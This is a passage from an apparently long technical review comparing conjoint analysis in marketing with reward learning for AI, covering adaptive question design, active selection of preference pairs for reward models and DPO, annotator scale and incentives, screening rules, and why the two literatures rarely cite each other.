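Suppose a camera buyer cares more about a unit of zoom than a unit of battery life. The first two answers show that the buyer wants both, so the third question trades one against the other. The buyer picks battery life by mistake, which makes the estimates 0.45 for zoom and 1.05 for battery life. The polyhedral method would treat battery life as more important from then on. The new method next offers 2.4 units of zoom against one of battery life. If the buyer takes the zoom, the estimates become 0.82 and 1.06. The fifth question offers 1.3 units of zoom, and if the buyer takes the zoom again, the estimates become 1.03 and 0.94, with zoom now correctly higher.

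Abernethy and colleagues compared the two adaptive methods with an orthogonal design and a customized one in simulations of 16 questions with four products each. For accurate respondents, both adaptive methods beat both fixed designs. For error-prone respondents, the new method had about 12% less error than polyhedral questions when both used hierarchical Bayes, but it beat the two fixed designs in only half of the comparisons. It did worst against them when respondents were error-prone and had similar tastes. The customized design had the advantage of using the true average part-worths, which are unknown in a real survey.

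Under the shrinkage formula for hierarchical Bayes, better questions help much more when tastes vary widely across people. Suppose each person's own answers give an estimate with a sampling variance of 4, and better questions would halve that. If true part-worths have a variance of 16 across people, the squared error in the combined estimate falls from 3.2 to 1.8, or by 44%. If true part-worths have a variance of only 0.25, the error falls by 6%, because the population average already predicts each person well.

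The researchers then ran an experiment on digital cameras with 500 people from an online panel, 125 for each of the four kinds of questionnaire. Everyone answered 16 choice questions, then four random ones, and finally ranked six cameras. The researchers measured how many of the four random choices the estimates predicted, how well they predicted the ranking, and how often they predicted the top camera. They measured each of these early and late in the questionnaire and took the mean and the median across people, which gave 12 results. The new method came first in 8 of them.

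These results only modestly support adaptive questions. The new method was never significantly worse than a rival, but we can be sure it was significantly better than each rival on only one of six comparisons. With 125 people making four extra choices each, a gap of less than about 6 percentage points in the share of choices predicted could easily be due to chance. Participants also had no money at stake, unlike those in the laptop-bag study.

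The outcome measures also suited the method. Because its questions pair products of equal estimated utility, the answers provide little information about the overall size of the part-worths. The simulations rescaled all part-worths before measuring the error, and the camera experiment scored only which products people preferred, so neither would reveal an error in overall size. A firm also needs that size to forecast market shares.

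### Two early results in reward learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking which of two short video clips was better. They fitted several reward models to the answers and asked about the clips on which those models disagreed most. For comparison, they also trained agents on randomly chosen clips, with simulated answers based on each task's true reward. In some tasks, the agents trained on random clips earned more of the true reward than those trained on selected clips.

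The researchers called their rule a crude approximation. Disagreement between reward models may show that an answer would be hard to predict, but not whether it would change what the agent does. They suggested directly estimating the value of the information an answer would provide, but left this for future work.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022) used disagreement between models to select comparisons for language tasks such as summarization. They measured the quality of the reward model itself, so agent training could not affect the result. The selected comparisons still did no better than random ones.

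They found that disagreement among the reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. The models all started from the same pretrained language model and initially differed only in the final layer, so they probably shared many of the same mistakes. If five models all give an answer a 90% chance of being preferred to another, but people prefer it only 40% of the time, the models agree and are all badly wrong. Selecting pairs by disagreement would never pick that one.

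### Choosing labels for a reward model

Results improved when researchers replaced disagreement with Fisher information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, using answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the annotator. The researchers trained a small neural network on numerical summaries of the text and treated its last layer as a list of features, so they could apply the usual formula for Fisher information.

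In each round the software drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and picked between 125 and 1,000 of them to label. Finding the best set would mean checking an impossible number of combinations. Shen and colleagues therefore calculated how fast the determinant would change if one pair counted for slightly more or less. For a pair with feature contrast x, this is proportional to

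p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x

where I is the information from the whole pool. The software takes the pairs with the highest scores. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs can both get in. That may be one reason why smaller batches, with retraining in between, worked better.

Shen and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was according to the annotator model. Two versions of this D-efficient design, one of which also counted the information from earlier rounds, did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the other rules.

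One of the rules they beat picked the pairs closest to a predicted 50:50 split, and another picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, so neither utility balance nor its opposite was enough without considering how the features of the two options differed. A third rule maximized the same determinant without the factor p(1 − p), like marketing's zero-weight design. It used the same kind of features, so its weaker results suggest that estimating this factor helps once a reward model has seen enough labels. Kveton and colleagues found the same in their image experiments.

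The selection rule closest to utility balance improved the most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This makes sense because answers to the same prompt that are about equally good are often similar, while equally good answers to unrelated prompts can have very different features.

In Zhao and Jun's experiments on the same Anthropic data, D-efficiency stalled. They attribute this to their version not using the labels it had collected, whereas Shen and colleagues updated both the predictions and the features after every round. Zhao and Jun's labels also came from people, whose answers are noisier than a reward model's.

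It's also unclear how widely the last-layer shortcut applies. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that such designs rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. Shen and colleagues kept the text summaries fixed and trained only a small network on top, whereas training a full-sized reward model can change the features used to pick the questions.

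### Choosing training pairs for DPO

The ranking of the selection rules changes when the same pairs are used to train the language model directly, with DPO, instead of a reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and tested several rules for choosing which two answers a large language model would judge. It then used each rule's dataset to train both a chatbot, with DPO, and a reward model.

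The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and answer quality as rated by an automatic judge. The researchers treated differences of less than 0.8 points in that column, or less than 2 points in the last column, as noise.

| Rule | Pair it picks | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
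| Random | Any two answers | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | Two answers that may be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst answer | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's answers | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to select pairs of responses that are likely to differ clearly. Both methods beat random pairs for training a reward model and for DPO. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than 60,000 random ones. More than half of their DPO advantage over random pairs came from the benchmark with the automatic judge. InfoMax, like many active learning methods, selects the most uncertain comparisons. It did about as well as random pairs for the reward model and clearly worse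 for DPO.

DeltaQwen collects no labels. It assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, and it had the best DPO score in the table. Most of the benefit to DPO therefore seems to come from pairing a good answer with a bad one, and the judge's verdict on such a pair seems to add little because it is easy to predict. A reward model trained on the same data gained barely a third as much as one trained on random pairs, since the data contained only one kind of comparison.

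This supports Guo and colleagues' case for clear differences and goes further, because DRTS and DeltaUCB choose pairs before the judge labels them. But their advantage depended on the training method. Random pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, though only when there were many of them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It studied online DPO, in which the model being trained writes all the candidate answers and new labels arrive as it learns. The active rule in the study first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in reward, as estimated by the model itself. This second step is the reverse of utility balance, so the study doesn't test the designs that conjoint researchers recommend.

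The main outcome was the win rate, the share of prompts on which an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one the model gave before DPO. Oh and colleagues describe the gains from active selection as negligible, but random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random pairs also did better in all six comparisons that used GPT-5 models, the strongest judges in the study. The largest gap among these six was 85% with random pairs against 66% with active ones.

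Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of selection and training compared with 9 seconds. This would matter less with human annotators, whose time could easily cost more than three minutes of computing, but the extra computing still isn't worth paying for when selection makes the results worse.

The rule did seem to prevent some breakdowns. When Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Its accuracy barely changed when it was trained on active pairs. But there were only three runs of each kind, and the 9.6-point average has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

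Average accuracy dropped by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active ones. One of those three was a Llama model that had no such drop with random pairs. Gemma-2B itself had a large drop with both methods on a different task. Active selection may make large drops less common, but there were too few of them to be sure.

The breakdowns also show that a win rate can be misleading. By the end of one run, Gemma-2B's win rate had risen above 70%, even though its answers had shrunk from about 206 characters to nothing on all 16 sample prompts.

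### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the two DPO studies' results probably comes from their candidate pools, since Melikidze and colleagues had a wide pool of answers and Oh and colleagues had a narrow one. If the quality of answers in a pool follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of 30 are about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, 3.6 times the distance of about 1.1 between two random answers. But if one model's answers vary only a quarter as much as answers from 30 different models, the best and worst of 30 from that one model will be slightly closer together on average than two random answers from the wider pool.

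The two studies also estimated the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the labels collected so far. Oh and colleagues used the DPO model's own scores. These are the same for every answer when training begins, so the reward gaps can't yet be used to choose between pairs.

Conjoint researchers have the most freedom in choosing questions, because they can design products with almost any contrast they want. A robot can do the same with simulated drives. With a language model, a useful question depends on the model happening to write two answers that differ in the right way.

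Selecting questions also helps less when there is little left to learn. Oh and colleagues suspect that pretrained models need so little steering that random pairs of the models' own answers are enough. Their harmlessness results loosely fit this explanation, since active selection helped most with Gemma-2B, the model most prone to breaking down. Better questions likewise add little to a conjoint survey when respondents have similar tastes.

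How much selection helps also depends on the number of answers. A wasted question matters more in a conjoint survey with 10 questions per person than for an RLHF team with 60,000 labels. If labels are cheap, the simplest way to improve a random sample is to make it bigger. Selection should therefore help most where labels are scarce or expensive, for example when doctors have to compare medical answers.

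Selecting questions probably looks more effective in AI research than it would be with human annotators, because Shen and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all used models as annotators. Models don't get tired, and they apply the same standard to every pair. In marketing, adaptive questions did best under these conditions and lost much of their advantage when respondents made more mistakes.

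A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. InfoMax beats DeltaQwen when researchers test the reward model but loses to it when they test the chatbot, so a team should choose its selection rule according to how it will use the labels. Varied and informative comparisons seem to work best for training a reward model, while pairs with a clear difference in quality seem to work best for DPO, at least when the candidate responses come from many models.

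In either case, the outcome that matters is whether people prefer the result. The laptop-bag study came close to measuring this by letting respondents spend $100 on a bag. None of the four recent language-model studies included human judgments of the trained models' answers.

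## Which other conjoint lessons has reward learning adopted late or left unused?

AI researchers have arrived at at least one more idea from conjoint analysis, though late and apparently on their own. In 2007 Toubia and Hauser proposed designing survey questions around the decision a manager has to make. In several papers since 2020, reward learning researchers have designed questions around what the machine will do. AI researchers have also partly addressed another lesson, that choices can't show whether a person has strong preferences or answers consistently. It is less clear how much they use two others: that choices predict behaviour better when people may have to live with what they choose, and that people often reject options using simple rules before weighing up the rest.

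### Measuring only what a decision needs

Suppose a padded sleeve adds $25 to the cost of a laptop bag, and the firm only wants to know whether people value the sleeve at more than that. A standard set of rating questions would compare a plain bag equally often with a bag that has a sleeve and costs $25 more, and with one that has a sleeve and costs $25 less. This gives the most precise estimates of the part-worths of the sleeve and the price, but only the comparisons with the more expensive bag help with the decision. If every question used that bag, the firm would need half as many answers. But it couldn't reuse the data if the cost of a sleeve rose to $35, because the answers wouldn't show what a sleeve or a dollar is worth separately.

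In *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, Toubia and Hauser (2007) turned this into a general method. They write the quantities that matter to a manager as Mw, where w is the vector of part-worths and each row of M describes one decision. If V is the covariance matrix of the estimated part-worths, the decision quantities have covariance matrix MVMᵀ. Their main criterion is the average of the variances on its diagonal, and they can give some decisions more weight.

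Toubia and Hauser's worked example is an electronic device with five possible features, each of which has to be worth $16.50 to buyers. The survey's prices differ by $50, so each row of M has a 1 for the feature and −0.33 for the price. An orthogonal design minimizes the variance of the part-worths, but the variance of the decision quantities is 11% higher. Toubia and Hauser removed this excess by tying the price in each question to the cost of the features, so that a device with more features usually costs more. Their design measures the five decision quantities more precisely, but it loses some precision on the part-worth of price.

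The gains are usually modest. Over 1,000 randomly generated sets of decisions, the method reduced the error by about 9% on average, or 14% when some decisions mattered more than others. The largest reduction, 30.5%, came from an example in which a restaurant chain chooses between a training programme, a new display and no change in each of four districts. Toubia and Hauser had worked on drug studies that cost about $450 per respondent, so with 300 respondents even a 10% gain would save $13,500. However, all these gains come from calculations and simulations, and Toubia and Hauser did not run a survey to see whether managers made better decisions. One of their criteria is also a version of a statistical criterion that Sibson had already published in 1972.

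*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises information gain for the same reason. Many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on telling them apart.

Suppose a car must either overtake a lorry or stay behind it, and its passenger is equally likely to be very cautious, cautious or hurried. Only a hurried passenger would want to overtake. One question would reveal whether the passenger is hurried, and another whether they are very cautious. If the passenger always answers correctly, each question has an information gain of 0.92 bits. But the first always settles whether the car should overtake, while the second settles it only if the answer is yes.

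Ellis and colleagues' rule can tell these questions apart. The designer supplies a score f for how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters. The software then asks the question that should lead to the highest value of

average of f(R, R′)

where R and R′ are two reward functions drawn independently from its updated belief. In the example, let f be 1 if both reward functions recommend the same action and 0 otherwise. The average starts at 56%. Asking whether the passenger is hurried raises it to 100%, and asking whether they are very cautious raises it to only 67%.

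Toubia and Hauser's criterion fits into this framework if f is minus the squared difference between two reward functions' values of Mw. The average of f is then minus twice the total variance of those values, so maximizing agreement minimizes the same variance that Toubia and Hauser minimize. Ellis and colleagues' version is more general because it adapts to each answer and can handle any definition of agreement, including whether two reward functions rank behaviours in the same order. None of the 41 references in their paper is a conjoint study.

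They do cite two earlier AI methods. In 2020 Nils Wilde and colleagues published a method that compares a robot's best trajectories under two plausible reward functions. It picks the pair of reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would do the most harm. This requires finding the best trajectory for any reward function, which can be slow. David Lindner and colleagues asked the questions that reveal the most about how potentially optimal policies differ. So AI researchers arrived at the idea about 13 years after it appeared in a marketing journal.

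Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on artificial data, a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, and Reddit comments. In each test, the software learned a reward from simulated people's answers in one setting and used it in another. The feeding robot, for example, learned where to hold the spoon with one model of arm and then used a different model. The new rule beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. But it also had a sample of the setting where the reward would be used, which information gain ignores, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit would remain if a robot learned and worked in the same setting.

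This lesson probably matters more in AI than in marketing, because a manager may find a part-worth interesting in itself, but nobody needs the individual parameters of a neural reward model. The risk is deciding too early what is irrelevant. If a car learns only on dry roads, its queries don't need to cover how much braking distance its passenger wants on ice. But two rewards that look equivalent on dry roads may lead to very different driving on ice.

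### Strong preferences or consistent answers

Choices reveal only the ratio of utility to noise, which is called scale. People choose the better of two options 73% of the time when the utility gap is 1 with the usual noise, and also when the gap is 2 with twice that noise. Doubling all the weights and the noise together therefore never changes a prediction.

Firms have often ignored the overall scale of a survey because exchange rates, such as $30 for a sleeve, don't depend on it. But Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019) showed in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that scale can change which product a firm should launch.

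They estimated part-worths for smartwatches and simulated two competing firms. The first firm to enter sells a silver watch, which about two thirds of people prefer. The second then chooses between silver and gold, and both firms adjust their prices until neither can gain by changing its own. The table shows the second firm's profit per potential buyer at both scales, with tastes held the same.

| Scale | Second firm sells silver | Second firm sells gold |
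|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $112.60 | $106.60 |
| 0.8 | $72.70 | $81.20 |

When scale is low, a price cut attracts few extra buyers, so both firms can sell the popular colour at high prices. When scale is high, buyers respond strongly to price, and the second firm does better by selling a different colour to avoid direct competition. The second firm's best choice changes at a scale of about 0.6. In a market of 11.9 million watches, picking the wrong colour at a scale of 0.8 would cost it about $100 million.

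Scale also depends on how researchers run the survey. Hauser and colleagues gave some people a survey with realistic, interactive pictures and a chance of receiving a watch based on their answers. Others got text descriptions with simple images and no such incentive. Three weeks later, both groups chose one of 12 watches or none. The text survey produced a higher scale, which researchers often take as a sign of accurate answers, but it correctly predicted only 24% of the later choices, compared with 39% for the realistic survey. People can apparently respond to simple descriptions very consistently without choosing as they would when shopping. The later choices were hypothetical for many participants, so they are an imperfect substitute for sales.

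Reward learning has adopted part of this lesson. Roboticists include scale in their models as the rationality coefficient, but they often have to assume its value. Ellis and colleagues set it so that about 95% of simulated answers favoured the option with the higher reward. Two people with the same tastes who each chose their preferred option that often would agree on about 90% of comparisons, whereas OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed on about 73%.

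An error in scale does not directly harm a robot that only picks the best trajectory, because doubling every reward weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged. The error can still lead to less informative questions, and in RLHF it changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Differences in noise between annotators can also distort the rewards. Suppose half of the annotators have a rationality coefficient of 2 and the other half 0.5, and all of them have the same tastes. A standard reward model fits one curve to everyone's answers. With plenty of labels for each pair, it would learn these gaps:

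| True gap | Consistent annotators | Noisy annotators | All annotators | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% | 94% | 2.8 |

The order is right, but the largest gap looks only 2.5 times the size of the smallest, when it is really four times. The noisy annotators' mistakes limit how one-sided the combined answers can be.

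The distortion is worse if different annotators label different subjects. Suppose the consistent annotators label medical questions and the noisy ones label travel questions. A true gap of 1 then becomes an estimated gap of 2 in medicine and 0.5 in travel. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, matching these gaps would multiply the odds of the better medical answer by 7.4 but those of the better travel answer by only 1.6. Training would change the medical answers more because their annotators were more consistent.

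Liu, Shi and Sun's algorithm, described earlier, gives each annotator a separate rationality coefficient, so RLHF researchers have at least one way to account for differences in noise. But if no annotator labels both subjects, the algorithm can't distinguish more consistent medical annotators from medical answers that differ more in quality. A company could solve this by giving everyone some of the same pairs. It should also be careful about using agreement to measure quality, because the smartwatch study suggests that a simpler labelling task could make annotators more consistent but their choices less like those of real users.

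### Answers with consequences

People answering an ordinary conjoint survey can choose a $200 bag without paying for it, so they tend to rush and to overstate what they would spend. In *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005), Min Ding and colleagues had people answer choice questions about Chinese dinners, then picked one question at random and carried out the person's choice. Since any question could be picked, people had a reason to answer all of them honestly. When people later chose one of 20 dinners or none, answers from the survey with consequences predicted 48% of their choices, and answers from the hypothetical version predicted 26%.

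This method only works if the researcher can supply every product in the survey, which is impossible for products that don't exist yet. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a version that needs only one real product. The researcher uses the person's answers to estimate what they would pay for it, then draws a price at random. If the estimate is at least as high as the price, the person buys the product at that price. Someone who values it at $80 may have to buy it for $90 if they answer as if it were worth $100, or miss the chance to buy it for $70 if they answer as if it were worth $60. In theory, people therefore do best by answering truthfully. This version also substantially improved predictions of who would buy an iPod.

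*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010) describes a third method, which uses a short list of real products that respondents don't see during the survey. The researcher ranks the list by each person's part-worths and gives that person the top product. The method predicted choices about as well as the random-price method, and people found it easier to understand.

*Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) collected the results of earlier experiments. Incentives improved predictions in nearly all of them, often by a third or more. But the share of correct predictions fell from 90% to 89% in one test on film streaming, and stayed at 32% in a repeated test on camcorders. Many of the experiments had fewer than 60 people per group, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

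The same researchers tested whether incentives still help when the questions are adaptive. They used Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC), a Sawtooth method newer than ACA. A respondent builds an ideal product from a priced list of features, marks similar products as acceptable or not, and then chooses among the acceptable ones in a knockout tournament. The table shows how often each type of survey predicted people's choices among food processors.

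| Survey | Choice of 10 | Choice of 6 | Choice of 6 or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, hypothetical | 19% | 26% | 23% |
| Fixed questions, incentives | 26% | 34% | 37% |
| Adaptive questions, hypothetical | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Adaptive questions, incentives | 41% | 50% | 46% |

With about 105 people per group, differences of less than about 12 points could be due to chance, but the groups with incentives did better in all six comparisons. In another experiment, where every participant received a pizza voucher, adding incentives to the adaptive survey raised correct predictions from 33% to 49%. This combination also took the longest to complete. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that incentives made people think for longer but did not always make their preferences more consistent. This fits the smartwatch results, where the more realistic survey with incentives produced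 less consistent choices (a lower scale) but better predictions.

In reward learning, how much a choice matters to the person making it varies a lot. People who compare two simulated drives never have to ride in the car, and paid annotators who compare two answers to a stranger's question don't have to use either one. Annotators who are paid per comparison also earn the most by choosing as quickly as possible. A chatbot user who picks between two answers to their own question can then use the one they picked, which gives some users a reason to choose carefully. But users can also use both answers, or click at random to dismiss the request.

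The marketing methods could transfer almost unchanged to personal robots. A feeding robot could ask a patient to compare ways of holding the spoon, then use one of the patient's choices at the next meal. The options would have to be safe, which rules out near-collisions, the most important cases to ask about for a self-driving car. For such cases, a company could copy the hidden-list method by learning a reward from simulated drives and letting the person ride in whichever of several safe cars that reward ranks highest.

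Incentives that let people keep the option they chose are less suitable for paid annotators than for conjoint respondents. A conjoint respondent is a possible buyer, so the researcher wants to know that person's own taste. An RLHF annotator often judges on behalf of other people or follows a company's guidelines. An annotator judging whether a medical answer is correct, for example, needs a reason to check the facts, and getting to keep the preferred answer doesn't provide one.

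Paying annotators for agreeing with each other would give those with minority tastes a reason to misreport them. In the earlier example, 65% of annotators chose the more detailed answer, so an annotator who prefers brevity would match a random colleague 65% of the time by choosing detail and 35% of the time by answering honestly. The payment would hide the differences in taste that personalized reward models are meant to learn. It may be better to have annotators ask questions they need answered, at least when the aim is to learn what they like.

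### Rules that come before trade-offs

ACBC asks which products are acceptable because buyers don't always weigh every advantage against every disadvantage. Someone may refuse to consider any car that isn't a saloon made by Toyota, Nissan or Honda, and for this buyer a better engine or a lower price won't make up for the wrong brand. Marketers call a rule that requires every feature to be acceptable *conjunctive*.

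Dzyabura and Hauser (2011), in *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, developed a way to learn such rules with adaptive questions. They tested it on 872 people in a survey for an American car maker. The cars varied on eight attributes, with 53 levels in total. Each level could be acceptable or not, so there were 2⁵³ possible rules, or about 9 quadrillion. The method has four steps.

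1. The respondent builds a car that they would consider buying, which shows that all eight of its levels are acceptable. A rejected car shows only that at least one of its levels is unacceptable.
2. The software gives every other level a probability of being acceptable, based partly on which brands people tend to consider together.
3. It finds the 1,000 cars for which the answer is hardest to predict. From these, it picks the one whose answer should most reduce the total uncertainty about the levels, and asks whether the respondent would consider it.
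4. It updates the probabilities and repeats the search.

In simulations with 16 levels and no mistakes, nine of these questions revealed as much as 32 questions from an orthogonal design. When the simulated people made mistakes, the method needed 11 questions.

In the real survey, each person answered about 14 or 15 adaptive questions and about as many questions on random cars, which the software drew in proportion to sales. Dzyabura and Hauser used the answers to fit a screening rule and an additive model estimated with hierarchical Bayes. They then predicted which of 29 further cars each person would consider. The table shows the prediction error in bits, where random guessing scores 0.562.

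| Questions used | Screening rule | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.475 | 0.537 |
| Random by sales | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Both | 0.451 | 0.560 |

Dzyabura and Hauser conclude that people seem to use screening rules, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The adaptive questions were designed to find such rules, and the screening and additive models did equally well on the random cars. The additive model also got worse when it had all the data, which points to a problem with the estimation. The best screening rule was correct 84.8% of the time, but predicting that people would reject every car would have been correct 82% of the time.

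They also argue that an additive model could imitate a screening rule only if some part-worths were about 10¹⁵ times as large as others. A strict order of priority among some 50 features would need a ratio that large, because each weight has to exceed all the lower ones combined, but a conjunctive rule doesn't. Suppose every unacceptable level subtracts 10 from a car's utility, all other levels add nothing, and the utility of considering a car starts at 5. The logit model then predicts that the person will consider a fully acceptable car 99.3% of the time and a car with one unacceptable level 0.7% of the time. An additive model does fail on more complicated rules, such as accepting only Toyota saloons and hybrid crossovers.

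The linear rewards common in robotics can therefore express many screening rules if they include the right features. The earlier driver had weights of 0.25 per metre per second of speed and 0.5 per metre of clearance, so going 4 metres per second faster makes up for reducing the clearance from 2 metres to zero. If the driver would refuse any drive that passes within a metre of another car, the designer could add a feature that equals 1 for such drives and give it a large negative weight. Separate part-worths for each clearance level do this automatically, but a roboticist who uses clearance as a single number has to think of adding the feature.

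Screening also matters less in a question with two options than in a shop. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, cite evidence that knowing which products a person considers removes 80% of the uncertainty about what they will choose. For example, narrowing 32 equally likely products to 2 reduces the uncertainty from 5 bits to 1. A robot that asks someone to choose between two drives starts with at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Dzyabura and Hauser note that people use screening rules mostly when there are many options or many features. Annotators may therefore still screen long chatbot answers, for example by rejecting a whole page because of one invented fact.

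The neural networks used in RLHF can represent complicated rules without a list of features, but comparisons don't provide the information they would need about whether an answer is acceptable. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the logit model's predictions. If both answers give dangerous advice, the annotator still picks the less dangerous one, and the label is the same as it would be for a choice between two good answers. The reward model may learn which answer is better without learning that neither is acceptable.

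Many conjoint surveys avoid this problem by letting people choose none of the products, which provides a zero point. An "About Equal" rating doesn't provide one, because both responses could be good or both could be bad. An RLHF team could instead ask whether the preferred response is good enough to send, and a robot could ask whether its owner would allow the preferred action. For a system that will search through thousands of possible actions, a yes-or-no question like these may be more useful than another comparison.

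## Why do the two literatures rarely cite each other?

The developers of several AI methods cite no conjoint studies, although their methods closely resemble conjoint methods from years earlier. The table covers seven AI works and one marketing paper, *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* by Dew (2025), which presents a method for choosing survey questions about products described by images and text. The last column counts the conjoint studies cited in each AI work and the studies of reward learning from comparisons cited in Dew's paper.

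| Work | Subject | References | To the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Games and simulated robots | 45 | 0 |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | Robots | 48 | 0 |
| Bıyık's thesis (2022) | Robots | 226 | 0 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) | Language models | 105 | 0 |
| Poddar and colleagues (2024) | Robots and language models | 74 | 0 |
| Ellis and colleagues (2024) | Robots and text | 41 | 0 |
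| Zhao and Jun (2026) | Language models | 35 | 0 |
| Dew (2025) | Conjoint analysis | 47 | 0 |

The AI works' reference lists contain 574 entries in total, including repeats across lists. The slides for Stanford's lectures on choosing questions add nine more, none of them from marketing.

This sample is small and not random. The lists also overlap, and Bıyık's thesis incorporates the 2019 paper. Even if seven independent papers were drawn at random and none cited conjoint research, about a third of such papers could still cite it. A single marketing paper is even weaker evidence about marketing.

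Some of the reference lists include work closely related to conjoint analysis, but not conjoint analysis itself. Bıyık and colleagues took their "About Equal" answer from Krishnan's 1977 paper in Management Science, the journal that published Dew's paper 48 years later. They also cite Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman's well-known textbook on travel demand, but count it among the works from "neuroscience and psychology" that support the logit choice model. Bıyık's thesis lists that textbook twice and also cites a statistics paper on the mixed logit model, which lets weights vary between people much as hierarchical Bayes does in conjoint surveys.

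### Papers that connected the fields

A few researchers tried to connect the fields, starting before most of the AI work was done. In 2004 Olivier Chapelle and Zaid Harchaoui presented their fast alternative to hierarchical Bayes at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2008 a team from machine learning and marketing (Abernethy, Evgeniou, Toubia and Jean-Philippe Vert) published their error-tolerant adaptive questions in a computing journal. So conjoint research was available in places where AI researchers look.

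None of the AI works in the table cites either paper, but conjoint researchers still cite them. Dew cites the 2008 paper. *ConjointNet* (2025), which replaces the usual linear utility with a neural network, cites the 2004 paper.

Roboticists have paid more attention to two 2010 papers from preference elicitation, the branch of AI that studies how a program should question a user before recommending something. Shengbo Guo and Scott Sanner worked on choosing pairwise comparisons between items with several attributes, fast enough for live use. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier worked on which set of options to show a user. Adaptive conjoint software has to solve both problems.

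Bıyık and colleagues cite both papers only for parts of their own method. They list both as examples of work that uses the logit choice model, and they cite Guo and Sanner again for the "About Equal" answer. A reader can take a formula from a paper in this way without following its references. In the thesis acknowledgments, Bıyık thanks Boutilier and others at Google Research for a perspective on preference learning outside robotics, but even with this personal contact, none of the 226 references is a conjoint study.

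*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) was an even closer link between the two literatures. It selects choice questions by information gain. It cites two of the polyhedral papers and Dzyabura and Hauser's study of screening rules, along with three machine learning papers that Bıyık and colleagues also cite. Bıyık and colleagues adopted the same selection rule two years later but don't cite the 2017 paper.

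Operations researchers have made more use of conjoint work. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) place their work at the intersection of conjoint analysis, preference elicitation in AI and robust optimization. They wanted recommendations that hold up in the worst case. The polyhedral method suited them because it didn't require them to estimate a probability distribution or update one after each answer. But they couldn't use it to plan all the questions in advance, so they developed a method for doing so.

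Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* cites three polyhedral papers and a textbook on choice-based conjoint. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* cites two of the polyhedral papers, work by Viappiani and Boutilier, and two papers on the theory of RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues took their estimator from one of those RLHF papers. A researcher could therefore get from polyhedral conjoint to Mukherjee and colleagues' work in two steps, but only since 2026.

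### Designed questions written by a language model

Language models have led some AI researchers back to something very like a conjoint survey. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) built a system, OPEN, to learn which news articles a person would like to read. They thought that language models were good at naming relevant features and talking to people, but poor at keeping track of uncertainty and choosing informative questions. OPEN therefore uses a language model for the first two tasks and Bayesian methods for the other two.

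1. The language model, GPT-4, names ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A statistical model sets a starting distribution over the user's weights, with the widest spread for the features at the top of the ranking.
3. The software picks the pair of options with the highest information gain. Each option has exactly two of the ten features.
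4. The language model turns this pair into a question in plain English, with an invented article to illustrate each option.
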